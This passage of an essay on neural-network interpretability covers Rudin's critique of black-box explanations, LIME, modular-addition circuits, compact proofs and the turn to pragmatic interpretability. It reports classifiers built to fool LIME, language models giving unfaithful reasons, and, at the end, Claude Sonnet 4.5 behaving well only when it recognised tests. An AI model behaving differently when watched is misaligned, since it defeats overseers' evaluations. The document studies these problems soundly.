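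So they propose explaining how the network came to be. For an artificial network, this means describing its architecture (the layout of units and connections), its objective (the score that training tries to improve) and its learning rule (how the weights change after each example). They point out that the papers that introduced AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, describe these three things and refer readers elsewhere for the data.

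The equivalents in a brain are its anatomy and the rules by which its connections change. Lillicrap and Kording expect these to be simpler than what the brain has learned because they must come from the genome, which holds at most six billion bits. This limit alone doesn't show that the inherited part is simple, since six billion bits is 750 megabytes, hundreds of times their figure for language. They rely more on the genome having only about 20,000 genes and much of it being redundant. They advise mapping the brain's large-scale wiring rather than every connection, and studying the signals that drive learning.

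### Does the recipe explain the network?

For redesigning a network, the recipe is more useful than the trained network itself. Lillicrap and Kording imagine giving a trained ImageNet network to someone with no idea how it had learned. That person could do little with it except classify more photographs, while someone with the recipe could build a better network.

But as with AlphaZero, the recipe doesn't explain why the trained network gives one answer rather than another. A doctor who wants to know why a network labelled a scan as cancer won't find the reason in the training code. The same code, run with different random starting weights, might have produced a network that labelled the scan as healthy.

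Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, go further and argue that the learning process is itself opaque. In the standard method, every weight changes at each step according to

new weight = old weight − ε × g

where g is how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nothing in this is hard. But g depends on the current values of all the other weights, which are changing too, so knowing the rule doesn't reveal where millions of such steps will lead. Bonini was in the same position with his firm.

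Even a one-line rule can have this effect. Stein and Raidl use a formula from population biology in which a generation of size x is followed by one of size 4x(1 − x). After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.530, and one that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996.

Training can be just as sensitive to small changes. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which a network learned its task with one method of choosing the random starting weights and failed with another, although the methods differed in only one setting. Researchers have few principles for choosing such settings and often guess. Stein and Raidl argue that experts who have all the code and data often still lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general character of a result without working it out in full.

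Their most striking example is less convincing. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed that changing one training image, too slightly for anyone to see, could flip a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang found the change by calculating which alteration would do the most harm, so the effect of the training data could be predicted, though nobody could have done so by looking at the image.

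Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is permanent, because the features of training that cause it also make training work. They think coarser descriptions of training might help, though, much as ecologists can describe whole populations without following each animal. Their argument undercuts the idea that anyone who understands 100 lines of code also understands what the code will produce. But it doesn't show that training is as hard to understand as a trained network, and Lillicrap and Kording can still say that researchers do useful things with the recipe.

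### Lindsay's reply

Lindsay asks Lillicrap and Kording how the brain differs from a trained network. If the lack of a simple account is a reason to give up on understanding trained networks, it seems to be a reason to give up on understanding what brains compute. Lillicrap and Kording more or less accept this, which is why they want neuroscientists to study learning instead. Lindsay thinks it is too soon to give up. She expects that some description will be shorter than the full list of weights and activity values. That is a modest expectation, since ordinary file compression meets it. It is harder to know whether the shorter description would help anyone understand the network.

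Lindsay suggests finding out by experiment, as Kording once tried to do with a microprocessor. Researchers would apply the standard tools of neuroscience to an artificial network, use the results to form a hypothesis about how it works, and then alter the network to test it. Without that last step, they could accept an explanation that is satisfying but false. For example, neuroscientists had long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus must be important for the task. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which this selectivity mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance. She says that if years of such testing produced no simple explanations, neuroscientists should count that as a finding.

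Lindsay and Kording both co-wrote *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), which shows that the two positions aren't so far apart. Doerig and colleagues say that a molecular-level model of the brain might explain no more than one brain explains another. They use networks to state theories that experiments can test. A researcher who wonders whether feedback connections matter for vision can train one network with them and one without, and compare both with recordings from a brain. The comparison can be informative even if nobody understands either network in detail.

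Vision scientists want a model that both predicts and helps explain what people see. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) judge that networks often predict very well but so far explain little. They add that any model that predicted complex visual behaviour well might be hard to understand, even one that scientists had built by hand from known principles. They advise choosing a model according to its purpose and accepting that a simple model with worse predictions is sometimes better.

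### Centaur and the cat

The old argument about whether a network can be a theory resumed in 2025, when Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. They added a small number of weights to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained the added weights on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments containing more than ten million human decisions. Centaur predicts people's choices well across many of these experiments. Binz and colleagues also reported that its internal activity had become more like human brain activity.

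Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of how people think. They call the mistake the "ascription fallacy", which is assuming that a machine works the way a person does because both produce the same output. Berkeley's calculator is a simple example. Centaur's agreement with people is also not very surprising, since it was trained to agree with them.

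Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other language models could match Centaur's results. In the two-step task, a participant makes a choice that usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, which may be rewarded. The researchers gave the other models written information about the task instead of training them on it. These models fitted the human data about as well as Centaur had, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the special training could also match brain scans closely. These results show that a good fit can't settle whether Centaur works like a person, because quite different systems also achieve one. They don't prove that Centaur works differently, and the evidence comes mostly from one task.

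Da Pelo and colleagues use Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark about the cat to warn against the opposite mistake of demanding that a model match everything. They place models on a scale from matching only the outputs to matching everything, and they put Centaur close to the outputs-only end.

If they are right, Centaur is an odd case for Bonini's paradox, because it has 70 billion weights that nobody can follow and yet may not be realistic about how people think. Psychologists can still use it as McCloskey allowed, to help develop theories. Binz and colleagues did some of this when they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model missed, and used those choices to improve the simple model.

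## Must a perfectly faithful explanation be the model itself?

Computer scientists often explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to it. For example, a bank might use a neural network to decide on loans, then fit a few rules to the network's decisions and give applicants those rules as an explanation. The network is a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

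Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining black box models in courts, hospitals and other places where a bad decision can do serious harm. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box. Any less faithful explanation misdescribes the black box in some cases, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on the explanation.

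Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of 130-entry forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does.

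The three rules could replace COMPAS, but they don't explain it, because an explanation has to match what the black box does, including its mistakes. Two classifiers that are each correct for 65 per cent of people could disagree about as many as 70 per cent of them, if they were never wrong about the same person.

### A rule that agrees 90 per cent of the time

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust them, and so can't trust the black box either.

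Suppose a court uses a secret classifier on 1,000 defendants. It rates a defendant as high risk if he has at least two earlier arrests, or if he is under 25 and out of work. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a simpler rule to the results, under which a defendant is high risk if he has at least two earlier arrests and low risk otherwise. Of the defendants, 200 are under 25, and 100 of those are out of work with fewer than two earlier arrests. The classifier rates these 100 as high risk and the rule rates them as low risk, but the two agree on the other 900.

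The court is better off than Rudin suggests in one way. It has the classifier's rating of every defendant, so it can compare each rating with the rule's. The two ratings differ for a 22-year-old with no job and no arrests, so the court can see that the rule doesn't explain his case, though it has no other explanation for him.

In other ways the court knows less than the figure suggests, because 90 per cent is an average. The rule is right about all 800 defendants aged 25 or over, but only half of the 200 younger ones. A judge who has heard only "90 per cent" would reasonably trust the rule as much for a man of 22 as for a man of 50.

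The rule can also mislead people about a case where its rating matches the classifier's. Suppose another unemployed 22-year-old has two arrests, and both the classifier and the rule rate him as high risk. His lawyer wants to know how he would have been rated with only one arrest. The rule would have rated him as low risk, but the classifier would still have rated him as high risk because of his age and unemployment. To find this out, someone has to run the classifier on an altered record.

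A rule can agree with a model in most cases without explaining its decisions. If a classifier rates 100 of 1,000 people as high risk, the rule "nobody is high risk" agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but doesn't explain why it rated those 100 people differently.

### The same answers for different reasons

Raising agreement to 100 per cent wouldn't remove the problem. Rudin says that most models for predicting re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in American data, an explanation could predict the model's ratings fairly well by citing race, even though the model never uses it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin says COMPAS may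 well use a different kind of formula with no separate role for race, though she doesn't claim to know, since COMPAS is secret.

An explanation can also hide a feature that the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that openly used race and gender, then generated rules that imitated it but replaced these with features that seemed acceptable, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw the classifier itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity, because other features may be enough to reconstruct the missing ones.

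"Perfect fidelity" in that proof means agreement on the people who appear in the data. If everyone with two arrests lives in one district, and nobody else does, a rule about arrests and a rule about the district will always agree. The rules give different answers only for a combination that the data don't contain, such as someone with two arrests who lives elsewhere. Agreement on every conceivable input would therefore show which inputs matter, but not how the model combines them, as with the two networks that compute the odd-number function correctly by different steps.

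### False models that help

Levins expected ecologists to learn from models they knew were partly false, and physicists also learn from such models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. It assumes that the molecules don't interact. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure only about 0.4 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the molecules' size and their attraction to each other. In a half-litre container, the pressure it gives is about 25 per cent too high. The assumption is an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that helps the user understand the gas, and a physicist knows when to drop it.

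The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that explanation models can work like the ideal gas law. We shouldn't reject them just because they differ from the black box, as we don't reject the gas law just because real molecules interact. According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), Fleisher relies on three similarities: both kinds of model simplify, pick out the features that made a difference, and focus on one pattern of cause and effect among many.

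Fleisher's argument fits LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions. Suppose a bank's network approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 and owes less than 10,000. It turns down a woman who earns 29,000 and owes 2,000. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the network on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies most like the original. Small changes in her income can reverse the decision and small changes in her debt can't, so LIME's explanation is that income mattered and debt didn't.

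That is false as a general account of the network, since nobody who owes 15,000 will get a loan. But it gives the woman the reason for her refusal and a way to change the result. Rudin therefore moves too quickly from "not completely faithful" to "not trustworthy".

The same example also shows how such an explanation can mislead. Suppose the woman borrows 9,000 from a relative to pay for a course and gets a better job. She now earns enough, but she owes 11,000, and the bank refuses her again. The explanation was accurate only for small changes, and nobody had told her how small they had to be.

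### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, but she thinks Fleisher doesn't ask whether actual methods succeed. She compares the gas law with a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The limit distorted something that mattered to the question people were asking, and it put too much of the blame on farms. The modellers later removed it.

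Evaluating an explanation should therefore begin with its purpose. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, while a regulator wants to know whether the bank discriminates. If race was the main reason for a refusal, advice to the applicant will leave it out because the applicant can't change it. That omission is harmless in advice, but an account of why the bank refused the loan would be deceptive if it didn't mention race.

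The evaluator then needs a justified method of simplifying and a rule for testing the result. Sullivan considers three rules. The strictest, "map", requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input. "Elimination" requires the black box to give the same decision without the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. "Prob" requires only that a chosen rule hold with a probability above a set threshold.

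The analyst's rule about arrests fails map because it matches the classifier on only 900 of 1,000 defendants. It passes prob with a threshold of 85 per cent but fails with a threshold of 95 per cent. Whether it passes elimination depends on the defendant. It passes for a man of 40 with three arrests, because the court can remove his age and employment from the record without changing the rating. It fails for the 22-year-old with no job and no arrests, because removing age and employment changes the rating.

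The jobless 22-year-old with two arrests is a harder case. "Because of his arrests" and "because he is young and out of work" both pass elimination, since either is enough for a high rating. Elimination can confirm that a reason was sufficient, but not that it was the only one.

Sullivan finds that LIME and similar methods risk failing her tests. In one comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85 per cent agreement with the black box. She knew of no experiment that had tested elimination directly. As a remedy, she suggests using several methods together, much as Levins advised ecologists to use several models, but she admits that nobody has a good way to combine explanations that conflict.

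Sullivan's last requirement concerns whether the people who receive an explanation can tell where it idealizes. London's Tube map shows the tunnels as straighter than they are, which is harmless as long as passengers don't use it to judge walking distances. Sullivan says the gas law works mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealizes. Defendants and loan applicants seldom know that much about machine learning.

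### Explaining decisions as people explain theirs

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli replies to Rudin by starting from the explanations people accept from one another. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want the councillors' reasons, not scans of their brains. Those reasons might be a belief that tall buildings would spoil a park and a wish to protect it. Zerilli thinks an explanation of a machine's decision can often take the same form.

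Zerilli borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people may treat anything as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps them predict it. Someone who assumes that a chess program knows the rules and wants to win can narrow 20 or 30 legal moves down to a few likely ones without reading any code. Zerilli argues that this kind of explanation need not describe the internal steps, and that it is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it is short enough to understand and predicts the system's behaviour much better than chance.

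One of his examples is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "It took snow as a sign of a wolf" is a very short explanation, and it is enough to show that the network's decisions were unjustified. (The researchers had deliberately picked training pictures in which the wolves stood in snow, so they could check the explanation against something they already knew.)

Zerilli and Rudin disagree most clearly about the explanation that cites race when the model uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli accepts that this explanation is partly misleading but still values it if it predicts the model's ratings. That seems right if the question is whether one group gets worse ratings, but it is wrong if a defendant wants to know what the model used, because the explanation gives him a false answer.

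His evidence that short explanations predict well is also weaker than it looks. He cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as showing that age and number of convictions were enough to predict the ratings of a tool with 137 variables. But the study found that those two variables could predict re-offending as accurately as the tool did. As with Rudin's three rules, two methods can be equally accurate and still rate people differently.

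Zerilli limits his argument to systems that learn to assign labels or scores, which he considers too simple to have deceptive motives. A language model that writes its own explanations differs because it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Zerilli also accepts that engineers need a deeper explanation to repair or control a system. His argument therefore helps the loan applicant much more than it helps researchers who hope to reverse-engineer a network.

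### When nobody knows where the explanation fails

Physicists know where the gas law fails because they have experiments and a more accurate equation. With a network, the more accurate account is the network itself, which nobody can read, though people can still run it. If an analyst draws 1,000 records at random and her rule matches the network on all of them, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rule fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 records from the same source. The test doesn't show how often the rule fails on records from elsewhere, or which records are the exceptions, and a rare exception may matter most for safety.

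Someone can also design a black box to defeat the test. In a 2020 paper that Sullivan cites, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones that LIME generates. LIME's explanations then left out the feature that mattered most.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations in science, provided that researchers acknowledge their limits and test them rigorously. This condition is sensible, but Oh also describes results that make it hard to meet. Some widely used methods for ranking features by importance can do no better than random guessing about how a network behaves. For most models of any complexity, finding an explanation that is both readable and faithful is computationally intractable, so a good explanation could exist but be infeasible to find.

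Even a perfect explanation of a model wouldn't show that the world works the same way, just as explaining a connectionist network wouldn't show that the mind works that way. A model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. Zerilli notes that this is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. The explanation "the model treats asthma as a good sign" could be perfectly faithful and still mislead a doctor about asthma. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that greater faithfulness can never show that the world works as the model does, even when the explanation describes a network's circuits.

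### Exact explanations that aren't the model

The replies so far defend imperfect explanations, but Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model is also doubtful, because "equal" can mean two things. An explanation that gives the same output as the model for every input describes the same function, so the two are equal in that sense by definition. They can still be very different descriptions of that function, and people understand some descriptions much better than others.

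For example, the odd-number function's 1,024-row table and its one-sentence rule give the same answers. Anyone who knows the rule can see at once that changing any single input reverses the answer, but someone with only the table would have to compare many rows to discover this.

Rudin adds that if a completely faithful explanation existed, the original model would have been interpretable. But finding the sentence would not make a classifier stored as that table any easier to read. The sentence would explain the classifier without being the table.

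A critic might answer that the sentence is faithful only to the outputs, and Rudin does want explanations to reflect the model's own calculations. But even a much stricter standard doesn't require the explanation to be the model itself. An engineer who recovers the source code of an ordinary program can compile it and check that every bit matches the original machine code. The source code then accounts for every instruction and has names and comments that help a reader. Nobody has done this for a large neural network, but the example shows that an explanation can be exact and still be easier to understand than the thing it explains.

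If a perfectly faithful explanation had to be the model, there could be only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many such explanations when they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two middle layers of three units each and output yes when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Many parts of this network could each do the whole task without error, and several interpretations fitted the same part. Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms by altering the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as it would under each algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, although they consist of different steps.

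This result counts against the identity claim, but it is also awkward for interpretability researchers, because two conflicting explanations can both pass their tests perfectly. A critic could still insist that only an account of every weight is completely faithful. Such an account has to contain all the information in the weights, though it can arrange and annotate them as source code does. Researchers usually want a less detailed description, which may leave out the weights and still be exact about the steps it describes.

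Rudin's claim that an explanation "must be wrong" doesn't follow from faithfulness alone. The claim also depends on the assumption that no readable description matches the black box exactly, which is false of the table but may be true of a large network. Her argument supports the narrower conclusion that anyone who has an exact, readable rule for a classifier can use that rule in place of the classifier.

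## If a short explanation existed, would the large network be needed?

If an exact, readable rule can replace a classifier, training the classifier seems unnecessary. According to the redundancy claim, companies spend fortunes on enormous networks presumably because they need them, so short explanations of those networks can't exist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott used a version of this argument against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

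### Terabytes against a paragraph

An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that people can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They write that success might suggest that a far simpler and more efficient model could do the same work, and that nobody had needed "such a complex system in the first place."

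They quote a 2018 interview in support, in which Geoffrey Hinton discussed networks that decide whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. If there were simple rules for doing that, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

The argument makes a one-paragraph explanation look unlikely, but a kilobyte is a strange limit. A thousand-page textbook holds about three megabytes of text, 3,000 times as much as the paragraph but less than a 300,000th of a terabyte. Students learn cell biology from books of that length, and most researchers would be delighted with a textbook-length explanation of a neural network.

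In *llm catapult*, the essayist Gwern describes intelligence as a search for programs that predict or optimise well, "where the optimal solution is a relatively long program." If he is right, language models are large because the task requires it. The success of large models fits this view, but also the view that large networks are easier to train.

### What "needed" can mean

When phone books were printed, a clerk at directory enquiries found a name in an alphabetical list and read out the number beside it. That sentence explains how the service worked, but nobody could run the service without the list. A language model presumably stores many facts that are just as arbitrary. A critic could fairly call the sentence an incomplete explanation, since it doesn't predict a single phone number. But an explanation that included the list wouldn't be short, so the claim that a short explanation would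 make the large network redundant doesn't apply to it.

A description can also be short and complete but too slow to be practical. Someone who had only AlphaZero's training recipe would have to repeat the whole training before they could generate a single move. So a short description doesn't necessarily provide the more efficient system that Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest it might.

Hinton's remark also assumes that people would have found the simple rules if there were any. This is reasonable for recognizing pedestrians, because researchers tried for decades to write such rules and failed. But it may not hold elsewhere, since people played Nim before anyone published the rule for winning it.

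More recently, DeepMind trained a network called AlphaTensor to search for faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers. In 2022 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids with 47 multiplications, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The best earlier method, from 1969, took 49. The network is no longer needed for that job because anyone can use the new method without it, but nobody had found the method in the more than fifty years before.

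A network may also need its size to learn, rather than to perform the task it has learned. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested this on image classifiers in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original values and trained again. Networks cut to less than a fifth of their size often learned as well as the full ones, but did much worse when the researchers gave them new random starting values. A small network could do the task, but the researchers had to train the large one to find it.

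Hendrycks and Hiscott supply some evidence against their own premise. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the models didn't need all of those weights. Later models also match earlier ones with fewer weights. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, rivalled Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion. This twelvefold reduction is far smaller than the billionfold reduction from a terabyte to a kilobyte, so it doesn't make a paragraph-long explanation any more likely. But it does show that a network's size is poor evidence of the size its task requires.

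### A network that adds on a clock

The best-known network with a short explanation adds two numbers modulo 113. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 is like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

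There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them. It has about 227,000 weights, or nearly 18 for every possible sum.

The network turns the numbers into angles. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the first number, a, by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the second number, b. Its middle part then multiplies these values to get the angle for the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

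cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every candidate answer c:

score = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the right answer. With a single k, however, some wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. An answer that is eight too high gets 0.998 when k is 14, but if all five count equally, its total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

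Nanda and colleagues found that a formula with these five values, and one coefficient for each, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The formula needs ten numbers, while the network has 227,000 weights. It leaves out the rest of the variation, but using it in place of the network's own scores made the predictions slightly better.

Earlier in training, the same network had memorised the sums it was shown and got most of the others wrong, so the formula would have described it badly. A faithful account would probably have had to include something like a list of the about 3,800 memorised answers. The network had 227,000 weights at both times, so nobody could have worked out from its size when it had the shorter explanation.

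Critics can fairly reply that this example fits the redundancy claim, because nobody needs a network to do clock arithmetic when a programmer can write "(a + b) % 113". Nanda and colleagues also knew the rule before they started, which made the network's method much easier to recognise. So the example shows that the size claim isn't true of all networks, but it is weak evidence about language models, whose tasks nobody knows how to program.

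Even this explanation left out how the units in the middle of the network together multiply cosines and sines, when each can only add up its inputs and replace negative results with zero. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, explains how this happens in similar networks. The units jointly estimate the area under a curve, each contributing a thin rectangle, and that area is roughly the required product.

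### The combustion engine and the record of every run

Lucius Bushnaq, who helped take apart the language model with 67 million weights, thinks it is too early to worry about how long a complete explanation would be. He compares his understanding of how GPT-4 can talk to the understanding a seventeenth-century scholar would have of how a Toyota Corolla can move. Gross quotes him in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies* as wanting "a basic understanding of combustion engines" rather than "a description of every single plate and cable" in the car.

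For a language model, that would mean a sketch of a program that could talk and that Bushnaq could write himself without training anything. He guesses that much of GPT-4's file consists of stored facts and common phrases. Researchers would have to learn how the model stores and uses these, but he wouldn't need to see more than a few examples. As in the directory-enquiries answer, someone can understand the service without reading the phone book.

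Bushnaq's aim is more demanding than explaining the phone service, however, because he wants a sketch that runs as a program, and the redundancy claim does apply to that. If a person could write a short program that talks, nobody would need a large network just to make a machine talk, though they might still need one for the knowledge it stores.

Other researchers told Bushnaq that a language model might have no key parts, only a huge number of small rules that each help a little. He could learn almost nothing from a sketch of such a model, even if it were accurate. Lillicrap and Kording expected something similar of Go. The success with modular addition is weak evidence against this possibility, because one tidy rule is enough to solve that task.

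Gross, who worked on proving software correct before he came to interpretability, replied to Bushnaq that the weights are the "wrong 'length'" to worry about. He thinks we should start from a record of every calculation the network makes on all its training data, which an explanation then compresses. For the network that adds on a clock, a single run takes more than 200,000 multiplications, so a record of all 12,769 runs would contain more than 2.5 billion. Even an explanation as long as the network's list of weights would be much shorter than that record.

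In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan (2025) interviewed Gross about how to measure the improvement. For example, a researcher claims that a network picks the largest of four numbers at least 95 per cent of the time, and then has to prove it. The crudest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which takes about a minute. But if each number can have 64 values, every extra number multiplies the time by 64. Six numbers would take nearly three days, and eight about 32 years.

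A researcher who knows how the network works can write a proof that covers many inputs at once. For example, if the network reliably attends most to the largest number, the proof might not have to consider every combination of the smaller ones. The time needed to check the proof then measures how much the researcher has compressed the record. The gap between the accuracy the proof guarantees and the network's real accuracy measures how faithful the explanation is.

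*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers that pick the largest number, and found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible. The main obstacle was many small errors with no pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross told Filan that he hadn't yet found a fundamental barrier to proofs about larger networks, though he said they were very hard to get.

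These proofs are a good counterexample to the redundancy claim. The program that checks a proof takes the network's weights as an input. A short proof can therefore explain why the network gets the right answers, but people still need the network to get them. Gross's measure doesn't show whether a person could follow the explanation, because a proof that is short compared with 2.5 billion multiplications may still be far too long to read.

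### Explanatory optimism

A network could have a good explanation that no person can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the most important part of a network, the algorithms it learns in order to generalise to cases it hasn't seen. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

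Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from compression. A table of a swinging pendulum's positions can be arbitrarily long, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. A network that generalises must have learned such regularities from its training data. They conclude that the network's internal steps already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. But they accept that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. The principle is supposed to take them from an explanation that exists to one that people can follow.

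The principle is necessary only because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field so strictly. They require a mechanistic explanation to follow the network from input to output without unexplained gaps, and to describe what is really there rather than a convenient fiction. If one essential step were beyond human understanding, nobody could understand the whole explanation. A researcher who is content with an idealization, or with explaining part of a network, does not need the principle.

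The principle doesn't require explanations to be short, so it and the size claim could both be true. It also applies only to what generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks memorise some answers and sometimes fall back on unreliable rules of thumb. Defenders of the principle could abuse this exception by dismissing any part of a network they failed to understand as a rule of thumb.

The strongest evidence against the principle would be a network that generalises well but still baffles everyone who studies it, even after researchers have traced and tested its steps. Past failures to explain language models are weaker evidence, because the researchers may have had the wrong tools, an objection that people can always raise. A version of the principle that experiments could refute would have to specify who the reader is, how long they have and how accurately they must predict the network.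 One such version would be that a graduate student with a year to study the network could forecast its answer to 95 per cent of new questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would probably accept the need for such details, since they argue that the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do.

Chess offers some encouraging evidence. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that didn't appear in human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. So people can learn at least some ideas that had been found only in a machine. But these were four of the best players in the world, and they learned to choose better moves, which is easier than understanding how the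 network chooses them.

### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should put less effort into the full explanation. They argue that interpretability should begin with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for a pattern across many units that goes with some trait, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it to change how the model behaves. They don't need to know which circuits produce the pattern.

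Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling its returns so far "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found a group of parts that seemed to handle one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has produced so little. One of its examples is a 2013 method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, which its inventors used to build a better classifier. This benefit came from a partial explanation, so it doesn't bring a complete one much closer.

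Nanda's views changed a lot. In an interview with Filan (2023), he compared his work to recovering a program's source code from its machine code, and said he held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding what a model is really doing. By 2025, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, he thought the most ambitious version of this goal was probably not viable.

That December, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming at complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team says progress had been disappointing and several problems remained unsolved. Networks store more features than they have units, so the features overlap, sometimes across layers. When researchers disable one part, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Sparse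 autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, leave errors that show no sign of going away.

These complaints are about methods. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several". They don't argue that a complete explanation is impossible, or that a short one would have made the network unnecessary. So their change of course supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice about where to put resources much better than the redundancy claim.

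Nanda and colleagues now prefer to pick a practical problem and see whether looking inside a model helps to solve it. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in 2025. The rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers understood very little of the rest of the model, and Nanda and colleagues think the case shows that they didn't need to.

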